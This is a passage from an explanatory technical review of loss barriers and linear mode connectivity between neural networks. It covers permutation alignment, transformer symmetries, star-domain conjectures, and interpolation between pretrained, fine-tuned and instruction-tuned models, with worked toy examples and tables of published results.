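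One study measured sharpness by adding random noise to each weight in proportion to the weight's size, which removes the effect of Dinh's rescaling. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with weight length as the complexity measure, the error rate was 49.5% for curvature at the solution itself and 3.4% for noise about half as large as the weights. For a VGG-13, it fell from 61.0% to 3.0%. The loss some distance from a solution is therefore often a good predictor even when curvature at the solution is a bad one. This is mildly encouraging for interpolation, which also moves a long way from a solution, although it tests only one direction and the noise tests many.

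Weight length no longer worked well when Cheng and colleagues pooled four architectures, with an error rate of 29.9% even for the larger noise. Using the overall size of the network's logits instead reduced the rate to 2.1%. Overconfidence may explain part of that success, since they predict the gap in loss, not in test error. For a Wide ResNet without batch normalisation, none of their sixteen combinations of sharpness and complexity had an error rate below 27%, and they leave open whether better measurements would fix this or some third factor is missing.

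## When the loss rises between two independently trained solutions

The loss can be high on the line between two networks trained by the same method, even when the two are equally good. In a 2014 experiment, for example, Goodfellow and colleagues trained a fully connected network on MNIST twice with different random seeds, so the runs differed in their initial weights, dropout masks and batches. The loss rose between the two solutions, so each is a separate local minimum on that line.

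They found no other minima on the line between the two solutions, and when they interpolated from a random point to a solution, the solution was the only minimum. They therefore did not conclude that local minima are a serious obstacle to training. They attributed the barrier to how training leaves the origin, where all weights are zero. The origin is a saddle point, a flat spot from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Training starts near it and can leave in several equally good directions. In their view, the two runs had left in different directions, and neither solution was better.

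### The barrier in the toy model

The two-weight network y = w₁w₂x from the introduction reproduces the barrier exactly. Its loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². On the line from (2, ½) to (½, 2), the weights are w₁ = 2 − 1.5α and w₂ = ½ + 1.5α, so

w₁w₂ = 1 + 2.25α(1 − α)

and the loss is

(2.25α(1 − α))² ≈ 5.06α²(1 − α)²

The loss is zero at both ends of the line and 0.316 at the midpoint. It rises only because the perfect solutions lie on the hyperbola w₂ = 1/w₁, and a straight line between two of them leaves that curve.

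For any two solutions (a, 1/a) and (b, 1/b), the same algebra gives

w₁w₂ = 1 + α(1 − α)(a − b)²/(ab)

The loss stays below a millionth when a = 2 and b = 1.9, but peaks at about 600 when a = 10 and b = 0.1. All four networks compute the same function, so the height of the barrier depends only on how far apart the two endpoints are on the hyperbola.

The hyperbola also has a second branch, where both weights are negative. On the line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1), both weights equal 1 − 2α, and the loss is

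(1 − (1 − 2α)²)² = 16α²(1 − α)²

Here, every path between the endpoints crosses a barrier, because w₁ must go from positive to negative, and where w₁ = 0 the output is 0 and the loss is 1. Yet the two interpolation curves, 5.06α²(1 − α)² and 16α²(1 − α)², have the same shape, so the plots don't show that only one of the barriers is avoidable.

The unavoidable barrier disappears in slightly larger linear networks. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) proves that if all weight matrices are invertible and there are at least two hidden units, any two perfect solutions can be brought into the same connected set by reordering hidden units. The toy model has only one hidden unit, so this reordering isn't possible.

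### Swapped hidden units

Reordering units affects barriers in ordinary networks too. For example, a network with two ReLU units can compute relu(x) − relu(−x). This is x − 0 for positive x and 0 − (−x) for negative x, so the output is always x. Swapping the two units changes the order of the weights but not the function.

| Network | Unit 1: weight in, weight out | Unit 2: weight in, weight out | Output |
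|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1 | −1, −1 | x |
| B (A with its units swapped) | −1, −1 | 1, 1 | x |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Each weight in A cancels with its counterpart in B, so the average network outputs 0 for every input. At any point on the line, the output is (1 − 2α)²x. If the target for x = 1 is 1, the squared error is again 16α²(1 − α)², so there is a barrier between A and B even though they give the same output for every input.

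Lim, Putterman and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof*, give the general argument. A network with one hidden layer computes W₂σ(W₁x), where σ acts on each unit separately. Let P be a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector. Replacing W₁ with PW₁ and W₂ with W₂Pᵀ gives

W₂Pᵀσ(PW₁x) = W₂PᵀPσ(W₁x) = W₂σ(W₁x)

The first step works because reordering the inputs of σ only reorders its outputs, and the second because Pᵀ undoes P. A layer of ten units can be ordered in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, all of which give the same function. Nothing makes two runs with different seeds end up with the same order.

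### Undoing the swaps

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in the ordering of hidden units account for the loss barriers between independently trained solutions. *Do Deep Neural Network Solutions Form a Star Domain?* (Sonthalia, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a formal version of the conjecture, in which every architecture and task has some width beyond which, with high probability, the units of one SGD solution can be reordered so that the loss barrier between it and another is close to zero. This property is called linear mode connectivity after permutation alignment.

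According to *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2023), the proof by Entezari and colleagues covers only two-layer networks at initialisation.

The conjecture lets each pair of networks have its own reordering of units. People often summarise it by saying that all SGD solutions lie in one basin once the units are in the right order, but that is a stronger claim, because it needs one fixed reordering per network that works for all pairs at once. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) separates weak and strong versions for this reason, and reports finding no formal statement of the strong version in earlier work.

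Finding a good reordering is a search problem. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, proposed three methods. One pairs units whose activations are similar, as in the procedure described earlier for REPAIR. Another trains the permutation directly to lower the loss of the mixture. The third, weight matching, needs no data, because it looks for the reordering π that brings B's weights as close as possible to A's:

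‖θ_A − π(θ_B)‖² = ‖θ_A‖² + ‖θ_B‖² − 2θ_A·π(θ_B)

Reordering the hidden units does not change the length of θ_B, so the reordered copy closest to θ_A is the one with the largest dot product θ_A·π(θ_B). In the two-unit example, the dot product is −4 with the units swapped and +4 after swapping them back, so weight matching recovers A exactly and the barrier disappears.

With several hidden layers, finding the best reordering of the units is NP-hard, because the best order for one layer depends on the orders of its neighbours. The usual shortcut is to fix all layers but one, find the best order for that layer (an assignment problem with a fast exact solution), and repeat with the other layers until nothing improves. The result may not be the best reordering, so the barrier after alignment is only an upper limit on the barrier that the best reordering would leave.

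Ainsworth and colleagues found almost no barrier between two aligned ResNet-20 networks on CIFAR-10 at 32 times the usual width, but a clear barrier remained at ordinary width. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much bigger loss of performance from Git Re-Basin than Ainsworth and colleagues did when they introduced the method. Sonthalia and colleagues, reviewing the evidence, cite work by Benzing and colleagues in which fully connected networks were in the same valley even at initialisation, while convolutional networks usually stayed in separate valleys after alignment. Deeper networks, harder data sets and the Adam optimiser also make barriers more likely.

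### Networks whose units cannot be swapped

Lim and colleagues tested the role of permutations by building networks without permutation symmetry. In each row of a weight matrix, they set a few randomly chosen entries to random values and kept them fixed during training. Each hidden unit then has its own pattern of fixed weights, so no two units are interchangeable. Both endpoints share the same fixed entries. If swapped units cause the barrier, it should shrink without any alignment.

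The table gives the test loss at the midpoint minus the average test loss of the endpoints, for at least five pairs of networks in each case.

| Network and data | Standard | Standard, aligned with Git Re-Basin | Some weights fixed, no alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.188 | −0.006 | −0.012 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.287 | 2.041 | 0.934 |
| ResNet, 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.640 | 0.509 | 0.031 |
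| Graph network, ogbn-arXiv | 1.475 | 0.269 | 0.095 |

Fixing weights lowered the barrier more than alignment did in every row. This is good evidence that interchangeable units cause much of the barrier, and that Git Re-Basin often misses the best reordering or that other symmetries matter. Distance alone does not explain the result, because the trained networks with fixed weights were often about as far apart as standard ones.

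The modification changes more than the symmetry, though. The modified networks overfit less and can take longer to train, and either difference might affect the barrier. The ResNet of ordinary width also kept a barrier of 0.934, with a standard deviation of 0.72 between pairs, so removing permutations did not make its loss surface simple.

### Why width helps

The usual explanation for the effect of width is that a wider layer has more possible orderings of its neurons, so one that aligns the two networks well is more likely to exist. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* casts doubt on this with experiments in which very wide networks needed no alignment. The table compares the drop in test accuracy at the midpoint, in percentage points, with and without weight matching.

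| Network | Data | No alignment | Weight matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 16× width | MNIST | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Fully connected, 16× width | Fashion-MNIST | 2.5 | 4.9 |
| VGG-11, 16× width | CIFAR-10 | 1.3 | 7.0 |
| ResNet-20, 32× width | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 | 5.1 |

Alignment made the average result worse in three of the four cases, though the spread between runs was large.

A version of the two-unit example shows how this can happen. Give each network four hidden units, and let A use only units 1 and 2 and B only units 3 and 4, with all other weights at zero. At the midpoint each weight has half its original value, so the output is

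½relu(½x) − ½relu(−½x) + ½relu(½x) − ½relu(−½x) = ½x

The output is half as large as it should be, but it still differs between inputs, and doubling it corrects it completely. When A and B use the same two units in opposite orders, the average is 0 and no rescaling can recover the information.

According to *Do We Really Need Permutations?*, trained wide networks come close to this separation. Few of their units are strongly active, and the active units in one network overlap little with those in the other. The weights of one network also give almost zero when they multiply the other network's signals. If both conditions held exactly, then at layer ℓ the mixture's output would be

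(1 − α)^ℓ × (A's output) + α^ℓ × (B's output)

At the midpoint between two networks with L layers, the logits are then the sum of the two networks' logits divided by 2^L. The midpoint network predicts the same class as an ensemble of the two, but with much lower confidence, so its test loss stays high even where accuracy recovers. The paper therefore rescales the logits before computing the loss, fitting the scale on 20% of the test set and measuring the loss on the other 80%. With this rescaling, the loss barrier falls towards zero as width grows.

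Low barriers required strong weight decay. Most of the experiments used a coefficient of 0.003, and at 0.0001 the VGG-11 and ResNet-20 networks had large barriers again. The proposed explanation is that strong weight decay gives the weight matrices low rank, so they respond to only a few directions of their input and leave room for a second network's signals. The experiments used only small image data sets because the networks had to be very wide.

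### Transformers

Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, have other symmetries besides permutations. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) sorts transformer symmetries into classes, and the class most important for alignment involves rotations.

A transformer passes a vector from layer to layer, and each layer adds something to it. Before a layer uses the vector, a normalisation step such as RMSNorm divides it by the root mean square of its entries. Rotating the vector does not change its root mean square, which is 3.54 for both (3, 4) and its rotated version (5, 0), for example. Rotating the whole vector, and rotating the weights that read it in the opposite way, therefore leaves the network's outputs unchanged. There are infinitely many such rotations, and permutations are a special case. Attention heads, the parts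 of a layer that move information between positions in the text, have further symmetries because their order does not matter and their behaviour depends only on certain products of weight matrices.

Theus and colleagues aligned two networks by weight matching over these richer symmetries, then improved the alignment by training it. In each training step they drew α at random between 0.4 and 0.6, computed the training loss of the mixture, and adjusted the alignment to lower that loss. The alignment rearranged one network into an equivalent one and left the other unchanged. The table gives their test-loss barriers for small vision transformers and a six-layer GPT-2-style language model.

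| Alignment | Vision, CIFAR-10 | Vision, CIFAR-100 | Language, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Trained, with only permutations between layers | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Trained, with rotations between layers | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

Permutations were not enough to remove the barrier, but rotations removed it on both vision tasks. In the language model, a barrier of 0.41 remained, which means the typical probability of the correct next word is about a third lower at the worst point on the line than at the endpoints.

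The training step hardly changed the order of the attention heads and hidden units that weight matching had found. Almost all of the improvement came from small corrections to the rotation. Anyone who aligns networks without data could therefore mistake a weight-matching barrier of 0.36 between two vision transformers for a real separation, when it comes from an error in the rotation. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) extends trained alignment to much larger models by adjusting both networks instead of one.

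### Curved paths

A straight line is the simplest path between two networks, but the loss often rises along it. In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and, independently, Draxler and colleagues found curved paths of nearly constant loss between separately trained networks, without aligning the networks first. Researchers call this property mode connectivity. Linear mode connectivity is the special case in which the loss stays nearly constant along the straight line.

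The simplest such path has one bend, at a third network C. A and B stay fixed while C is trained to keep the loss low at random points on the segments from A to C and from C to B. In the toy model, the highest loss is 0.316 on the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2) and 0.016 on the path through (1, 1). Moving C slightly towards the origin lowers the highest loss further.

Spare units make such paths easy to find. Suppose the network that computes relu(x) − relu(−x) has a third unit whose weights are all zero. Then one can exchange units 1 and 2 without ever changing the output:

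1. Give unit 3 the same incoming weight as unit 1. Its outgoing weight is zero, so nothing changes.
2. Lower unit 1's outgoing weight from 1 to 0 while raising unit 3's from 0 to 1. Both units compute relu(x), so the sum stays the same.
3. Unit 1 is now free. Change its incoming weight to match unit 2's, then shift unit 2's outgoing weight to unit 1 in the same way.
4. Unit 2 is now free. Change its incoming weight to match unit 3's, shift unit 3's outgoing weight to unit 2, and reset unit 3 to zero.

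Each move is a straight segment with zero loss, but the direct line between the two networks still passes through a network that outputs 0. Without the spare unit, no zero-loss path connects them, because unit 1's incoming weight would have to pass through zero while the network still depends on it. *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* cites a result that agrees with this example, that networks are mode connected if they still work after a random share of their weights is removed and the rest are rescaled.

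Low-loss curved paths are so common that finding one tells us little about a particular pair of networks. Sonthalia and colleagues cite work that found them even between networks from different training schemes, and other work that found low-loss volumes joining several solutions. Low loss along the straight line is a much more demanding test. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) observes that networks usually pass it only if they share the early part of their training or have been aligned first.

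### When two copies of one run stay connected

Frankle and colleagues measured how much training two copies of a network must share to end up linearly mode connected. They call the network stable at step k if sharing the first k steps is enough, provided the copies then differ only in data order and augmentation.

For the smallest network, a fully connected one on MNIST, the copies stayed connected even at k = 0. Larger networks became stable only after some training before the copies were made, about 3% of the full run for a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and about 20% for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. If Frankle and colleagues made the copies earlier, the finished networks had a barrier between them, although they had the same initial weights and performed equally well.

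Early randomness determines which linearly connected region a run ends in, and later randomness only moves it around within that region. A barrier between runs that split halfway through training would therefore be surprising, unlike one between runs that split at step 0.

The result also limits how much of the barrier swapped units can explain. Copies that share their initial weights start with their units in the same order, so a barrier between them cannot come from unrelated initial orders. Training may still give similar roles to different units in the two copies, or the copies may have learned different features. The barrier alone is not enough to distinguish between these possibilities.

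### A centre that connects to every solution

Since networks of ordinary width often keep a barrier after alignment, Sonthalia and colleagues proposed a weaker conjecture, the star-domain conjecture. It holds that SGD solutions, after suitable reordering of their neurons, form a star domain, which is a set with at least one point that a straight line inside the set can connect to any other point. In a starfish shape, for example, the centre has such a line to the tip of every arm, but the line between two tips leaves the body. The solution at the centre is called a "star model". Under Entezari's stronger conjecture, every solution would be a centre.

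The claim is also stronger than mode connectivity, because the same star model must work as the middle network for every pair of solutions, whereas paths with one bend can use a different middle network for each pair.

To look for a star model, they trained 50 ordinary networks and then a 51st with a different objective. At the start of each epoch, they aligned the 50 networks with the current star model by weight matching. At each step, they picked one of the 50 at random, computed the training loss at a random point on the line between it and the star model, and updated only the star model. They then measured the barrier between the star model and each of five networks not used in its training. The table gives barriers in training loss, all after alignment. The DenseNet and ImageNet rows are the hardest cases.

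| Network and data | Between two ordinary networks | Between star model and held-out network | Training loss: ordinary | Training loss: star model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.383 | 0.078 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 2.905 | 0.756 | 0.004 | 0.005 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 6.920 | 3.735 | 0.006 | 0.635 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 5.948 | 2.794 | 0.711 | 1.380 |

The star model always had a lower barrier, and on CIFAR-10 the barrier kept falling as the number of networks used to train it rose from 2 to 50. But the barrier of 2.8 on ImageNet is too high for the networks to be usefully connected. In the last two rows the star model also fitted the training data much worse than an ordinary network, so it is doubtful whether it belongs to the set of solutions.

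Sonthalia and colleagues prove the conjecture only for two-layer linear networks with one input, weights of fixed length and growing width. They acknowledge that many of their barriers are well above zero, and expect more source networks and better alignment to lower them. For now, the conjecture is plausible for small image tasks and open for harder ones.

### Small gains near the endpoints

The measurements so far concern the highest point on the line. In November 2026 Kiss and colleagues looked instead for the best-performing mixture of the two networks. They call the small accuracy peak near each endpoint of an aligned pair a BUMP, for Brief Unexpected Mid-Interpolation Peak.

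Their 50 pairs of ResNet-20 networks per width give 100 comparisons, because each pair has one mixture near each endpoint. At 16 times the usual width and α = 0.1, the gain averaged 0.18 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.14, so the average is many standard errors above zero. The table also gives the average change in test accuracy, with α fixed in advance, for other widths, data and networks. Tiny-10 is a small convolutional network without residual connections.

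| Network and data | Pairs | 4× width | 8× width | 16× width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Aligned | +0.05 | +0.12 | +0.18 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | Not aligned | −0.04 | −0.04 | −0.07 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Aligned | +0.20 | +0.23 | +0.32 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | Not aligned | +0.09 | −0.04 | −0.01 |
| Tiny-10, CIFAR-10 | Aligned | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.05 |
| Tiny-10, CIFAR-10 | Not aligned | +0.03 | +0.08 | +0.05 |

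Alignment clearly matters for the ResNets, but its effect on Tiny-10 is uncertain. At these values of α, unaligned Tiny-10 pairs gained as much as aligned pairs or more. Kiss and colleagues do find larger gains for aligned pairs at 16× width when they pick α on the test set (0.18 against 0.09), but that comparison includes the selection bias described earlier.

Networks saved earlier in training gained more here too. At 16× width the average gain was 0.73 points after 60 epochs, 0.51 after 180 and 0.18 after the full 250. When Kiss and colleagues set the smallest 95% of the weights to zero, the networks' accuracy fell from about 94.5% to 74.6%, and the gain rose to about 1.5 points.

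The earlier controls count against the idea that the improvement is just regularisation, in which a small change in any direction helps an overfit network by blurring its fit to the training data. Moving towards a random point, or reversing the change for about half of the weights, keeps the size of the step but not its direction, and neither raised accuracy at a value of α fixed in advance. When the random points were five times as far away as the partner, accuracy stayed constant for a short stretch and then fell sharply.

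Adding noise to the endpoint's rescaled logits to imitate the mixture did not help either. Noise of constant size lowered accuracy by about 0.02 points, and noise whose size varied with the logit lowered it by about 0.09.

These controls rule out the idea that any perturbation of the right size helps, but not a narrower form of regularisation in which only movement towards another trained network helps.

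The mixture does not seem to copy the partner's particular answers. At 16× width, it corrected the endpoint on about 60 test images. Its new answer matched the partner's top choice on 41 of these, and matched the top choice of a third network, not used in the mixture, on 39. Kiss and colleagues suggest that the partner provides an "informed" regularisation that sharpens the endpoint's own decisions, but they do not establish the mechanism.

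Performance can therefore improve a short way along the line even when there is a barrier at the midpoint. The gain is much smaller than that from an ordinary ensemble. On held-out images, averaging the predictions of two fully trained networks raised accuracy by about 0.8 points over a single network, while mixing their weights raised it by about 0.2.

### What a barrier licenses

A barrier on the straight line between two networks shows that mixtures of their weights, with the units in their current order, perform worse than the networks themselves. That is reason enough not to average the weights. The barrier does not show that the networks differ in quality or in what they compute, since there can be a barrier between a network and a copy of it with the hidden units reordered. It also does not rule out a low-loss curved path between the two networks.

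| Question | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Is one network better than the other? | Test loss and test error at α = 0 and α = 1 |
| Do the networks compute different things? | Their predictions on the same inputs |
| Does the barrier come from the order of the units? | The barrier after alignment, as an upper limit |
| Does any low-loss path exist? | The loss along a bent path with a trained middle network |

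If alignment removes the barrier, a low-loss line exists between equivalent copies of the networks. A remaining barrier is less conclusive. The alignment method may have missed a better reordering, the architecture may have symmetries that the method ignored, as in the transformers above, or the two networks may really be in separate regions.

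## Lines between pretrained and fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning continues training an existing network on new data, usually for a narrower task. Two fine-tuned copies of one pretrained network share all of its pretraining, and the straight line between them usually has no loss barrier. The line from the pretrained network to a fine-tuned one often has no barrier either, but these two networks are good at different things, so which one performs better depends on the evaluation data.

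### Pretrained pairs and pairs trained from scratch

*What is being transferred in transfer learning?* compared lines between fine-tuned networks with lines between networks trained from scratch. The researchers trained ResNet-50 classifiers on 50,000 images from each of four datasets: chest X-rays, and photographs, clip art and quick sketches of the same 345 kinds of object. The fine-tuned networks started from weights trained on ImageNet. None of the networks had batch normalisation, so faulty normalisation statistics cannot explain the results.

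Two fine-tuned networks generally had no barrier between them, and some interpolated networks performed slightly better than either original. Two networks trained from scratch had a clear barrier, and starting them from identical random weights reduced it only slightly. Sharing initial weights is therefore not enough to remove the barrier, and those weights also need some prior training.

One reason is that fine-tuned copies inherit the same order of hidden units. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, tested how well that order survives in a language model using cosine similarity, which is 1 for weight vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. In one block of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the hidden-unit weights of the base model and its instruction-tuned version had a similarity of about 1.000. Randomly reordering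 the base model's units left the block's output unchanged but cut the similarity to 0.002, so the high similarity shows that instruction tuning had left the units in place.

In the two-weight toy model, the barrier was also lower when the two solutions were closer together. Real fine-tuned networks end up close together, as measured by the distance between their weight vectors.

| Training images | Distance between two fine-tuned networks | Distance between two networks trained from scratch |
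|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 193 | 815 |
| Clip art | 178 | 822 |
| Quick sketches | 219 | 777 |
| Chest X-rays | 200 | 255 |

The X-ray row shows that distance alone does not explain the barrier. The two networks trained from scratch had a barrier between them, although they were only about a quarter farther apart than the fine-tuned ones.

The rest of the explanation is probably that pretraining carries a network past the early phase in which random choices determine where training ends up, as in Frankle and colleagues' experiments with shared early training. The transfer study offers some support for this, because fine-tuning from a checkpoint saved before the end of pretraining could work as well as fine-tuning from the final one. Accuracy after fine-tuning on sketches stopped improving after about 10 epochs of pretraining, while accuracy on photographs and clip art kept improving until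 about epoch 60.

The fine-tuned networks also had more similar internal features. On the X-rays, a similarity score for the outputs of the first group of layers was 0.82 for a fine-tuned pair and 0.01 for a pair trained from scratch. The researchers also say that fine-tuned networks make similar mistakes, but the clip-art counts are weak evidence for this. About 16% of a fine-tuned network's mistakes were on pictures its partner got right, compared with about 13% for networks trained from scratch. Fine-tuned pairs disagreed on fewer pictures mainly because they made fewer mistakes.

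Petiton, Grigis and colleagues (2026), in *How and Why Does Deep Ensemble Coupled with Transfer Learning Increase Performance*, repeated the interpolation test on networks trained to distinguish brain scans of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia from those of healthy controls. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random patient above a random control, at 30 values of α. It stayed nearly level between two networks pretrained on scans of healthy brains and dropped between two networks trained from scratch.

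The test sets had only 131 and 133 people, and each curve came from one selected pair. The networks were DenseNets, which normally use batch normalisation, and the paper does not mention recomputing the batch normalisation statistics, so part of the drop may be an artefact.

On schizophrenia, their pretrained networks were connected but hardly better than networks trained from scratch. Single pretrained networks averaged 72.8% and networks trained from scratch 72.5%, a difference well within the spread between runs. The pretrained networks also gained less from ensembling 40 networks (1.4 points against 1.8), as one would expect of networks that resemble each other.

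### From a run's best checkpoint to its last

The same two studies looked at overfitting by interpolating between two checkpoints from a single run, the one with the best test result and the last one. If the last checkpoint is worse on test data, the run has overfit, and the loss along the line between them shows whether a rise separates the two.

In the chest X-ray experiment, networks eventually overfit with or without pretraining. The line from the best to the last checkpoint had a small loss barrier for networks trained from scratch and none for fine-tuned ones. The fine-tuned networks stayed within one low-loss region, so the points between their two checkpoints were usable networks. The barrier means that mixing the two checkpoints of a network trained from scratch would have given a worse network.

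The comparison is flawed because the networks trained from scratch ran for 400 epochs, and so had more time to drift than the fine-tuned ones, which ran for 200. But when Petiton and colleagues trained both kinds for 200 epochs, they got the same pattern. They conclude that once a pretrained network reaches its best performance, it stays there. The interpolation does not show this, because a flat curve between two checkpoints does not describe the path that training took between them.

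A flat curve between the pretrained and fine-tuned networks does not rule out problems. At the end of training on X-rays, the fine-tuned networks had a better test AUC than the networks trained from scratch but also a higher test loss. Overconfidence would produce this result because it raises the loss without changing the ranking of patients. The check therefore needs to measure both test loss and either AUC or error along the same line.

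### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images

In the pairs described so far, both networks were trained on the same images. The transfer study also interpolated between networks trained on different kinds of images, such as photographs and clip art, and tested the interpolated networks on one of those kinds. When both networks had started from pretrained weights, accuracy rose in the middle of the line.

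*Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2021) uses the pretrained network itself as an endpoint. This is impossible for most classifiers, because the pretrained network lacks the right output layer. CLIP can classify ImageNet pictures before any fine-tuning because it matches each picture against candidate captions such as "a photo of a lemon". The original CLIP is at α = 0 and the version fine-tuned on ImageNet is at α = 1.

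They measured accuracy on ImageNet and on five test sets whose images come from different distributions: a re-collected ImageNet test set, artistic renditions, sketches, objects in unusual settings, and photographs that an older network had misclassified. The table gives accuracy in percent for their largest CLIP model.

| α | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.6 | 73.3 |
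| 0.2 | 83.2 | 76.7 |
| 0.35 | 85.7 | 77.4 |
| 0.5 | 86.8 | 76.9 |
| 0.65 | 87.1 | 75.5 |
| 0.8 | 86.9 | 73.3 |
| 1 | 86.2 | 68.6 |

ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under distribution shift fail all three agreement checks. Fine-tuning raised ImageNet accuracy by 9.6 points and lowered shifted accuracy by 4.7, so the two measures rank the endpoints in opposite orders. ImageNet accuracy peaks between α = 0.60 and 0.70, while shifted accuracy peaks at 0.35. Across the 21 values of α that Wortsman and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between the two accuracies is about −0.14.

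However, the two accuracies trade off only between α = 0.35 and α = 0.70. Both rise with α below that range and fall above it. The fine-tuned network is a poor choice by either measure, since the mixture at α = 0.40 matches its 86.2% on ImageNet and is 8.7 points more accurate on the shifted sets.

The α that gives the highest accuracy differs between the shifted test sets. It is 0.50 on the re-collected ImageNet pictures, the set most like the fine-tuning data, and between 0.20 and 0.30 on artistic renditions. This fits the idea that the best point moves towards the pretrained network as the test images become less like the fine-tuning images.

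Choosing these peaks on the test sets makes the best results slightly optimistic. Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing else is known about the task. This fixed value still beat the fine-tuned network by 0.6 points on ImageNet and 8.3 on the shifted sets, so selection bias does not explain the gain.

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" gives a good explanation of how averaging pretrained and fine-tuned weights works, but only for the case where fine-tuning changes just the last layer. Averaging weights is then the same as averaging outputs. The pretrained network had the larger gap between its top two scores on shifted images, and the fine-tuned network had the larger gap on ImageNet, so the average tends to follow whichever network is more reliable on a given image. This argument no longer applies exactly when fine-tuning changes every layer.

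The evidence is also limited to accuracy. On all six test sets, accuracy along the path between the two models never fell below the linear interpolation of the endpoint accuracies. There was therefore no accuracy barrier, but this result does not determine the exact shape of the loss surface.

Interpolation solved a problem that ImageNet accuracy alone would have hidden. With a smaller CLIP model, two learning rates that differed tenfold gave ImageNet accuracies only 0.3 points apart, but accuracies on shifted data that differed by as much as 8 points.

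### Fine-tuned text classifiers that fall into groups

Two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained model can still have a loss barrier on the line between them. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* found such barriers among text classifiers fine-tuned for three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, whether two questions mean the same thing, and whether a sentence is grammatical. On each task, the networks fell into distinct groups, with no significant test-loss barrier between networks in the same group but a large one between networks from different groups.

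The researchers then tested the networks on diagnostic datasets, which contain examples built to expose a particular shortcut. For example, "The lawyer thanked the judge" does not imply "The judge thanked the lawyer", although both sentences have the same words. A classifier that relies on shared words will get this pair wrong. On these datasets, one group of networks acted much like a model that ignores word order, while another relied on rules of thumb about sentence structure.

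Reordered hidden units probably do not explain the barriers. When the researchers applied the alignment methods of Git Re-Basin to units within attention heads, the best match they found left every unit in place. They acknowledge that the search may have missed a better reordering.

They conclude that a pretrained network may favour a small set of basins instead of committing to one. The image experiments do not contradict this, since they compared two runs per task and could easily have missed a second group. Testing whether fine-tuning lands in one region requires many runs and a measurement of the barrier between every pair.

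The groups are also a reason to take a barrier on ordinary test data seriously, since it can be a sign that two classifiers will behave differently on unusual data. Only the diagnostic data can confirm that they do.

### Language models and their base models

Developers of language models usually publish a base model, trained to predict the next word of ordinary text, and variants trained further to follow instructions or to reason. In September 2026 Wang measured the loss along lines between several Qwen, Llama and Mistral base models and their variants, using eleven values of α and 24 passages of Wikipedia text with 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) each. In the results below, the base model is at α = 0 and the variant is at α = 1.

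For four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the loss rose smoothly from the base model to its instruction-tuned variant, by only 0.04 to 0.09 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms). Mixing one block at a time changed the loss by at most 0.006 nats.

| Variant | Similarity to base weights | Largest rise above the variant's loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Four instruction-tuned models | Above 0.99 | 0.00 |
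| Llama-3.2-1B, instruction-tuned | 0.990 to 0.995 | 2.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.70 | 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0.53 | 7.8 |

The coding and mathematics models had extensive further pretraining on specialised text. A 6.7-nat rise in loss divides the typical probability of the correct next token by about 800, so those lines pass through networks that do not work.

Wang measures these rises from the variant's loss alone, so they are not barriers in the usual sense. The Llama curve climbs from 3.22 nats at the variant to 5.91 at the base model. Subtracting the average of the two endpoint losses from 5.91 gives a barrier of about 1.3 nats. Measured against a straight line between the endpoints, the barrier would be zero if the loss rose linearly.

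The high loss at the base end is suspicious because a working base model should predict Wikipedia text well. Wang describes interpolating only the transformer blocks. If the embedding and output layers keep the variant's values, the model at the base end is a hybrid of the two models.

The Qwen results show the same problem. The lines from the coding, mathematics and instruction-tuned 1.5B models all end at the same base model, and on the instruction-tuned line that end had a slightly lower loss than the variant. If the base model's loss were 6.7 nats above the coding variant's, it would be at least 6.7, and the instruction-tuned model's would be higher still, which is implausible for a working language model. So either the loss peaks partway along the line or the end is not the true base model. The experiment shows that mixing these models' blocks breaks them, but not where the loss rises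 on the line between the two original models.

Wang's discussion section adds to the confusion by listing measurement of the loss along such a path as future work, although the results section reports that measurement.

The flat curves are limited in a different way, because they measure only how well the networks predict Wikipedia text and do not reflect other changes. Base models are meant for this kind of prediction, so it is unsurprising that the base end did slightly better. In Wang's other tests, replacing all 32 blocks of the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B with the base model's blocks lowered its score on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, from 59.3% to 51.7%, but hardly changed its score on the general-knowledge test MMLU. In a small trial with 12 prompts, the resulting network continued the text instead of answering in the instruction-following format.

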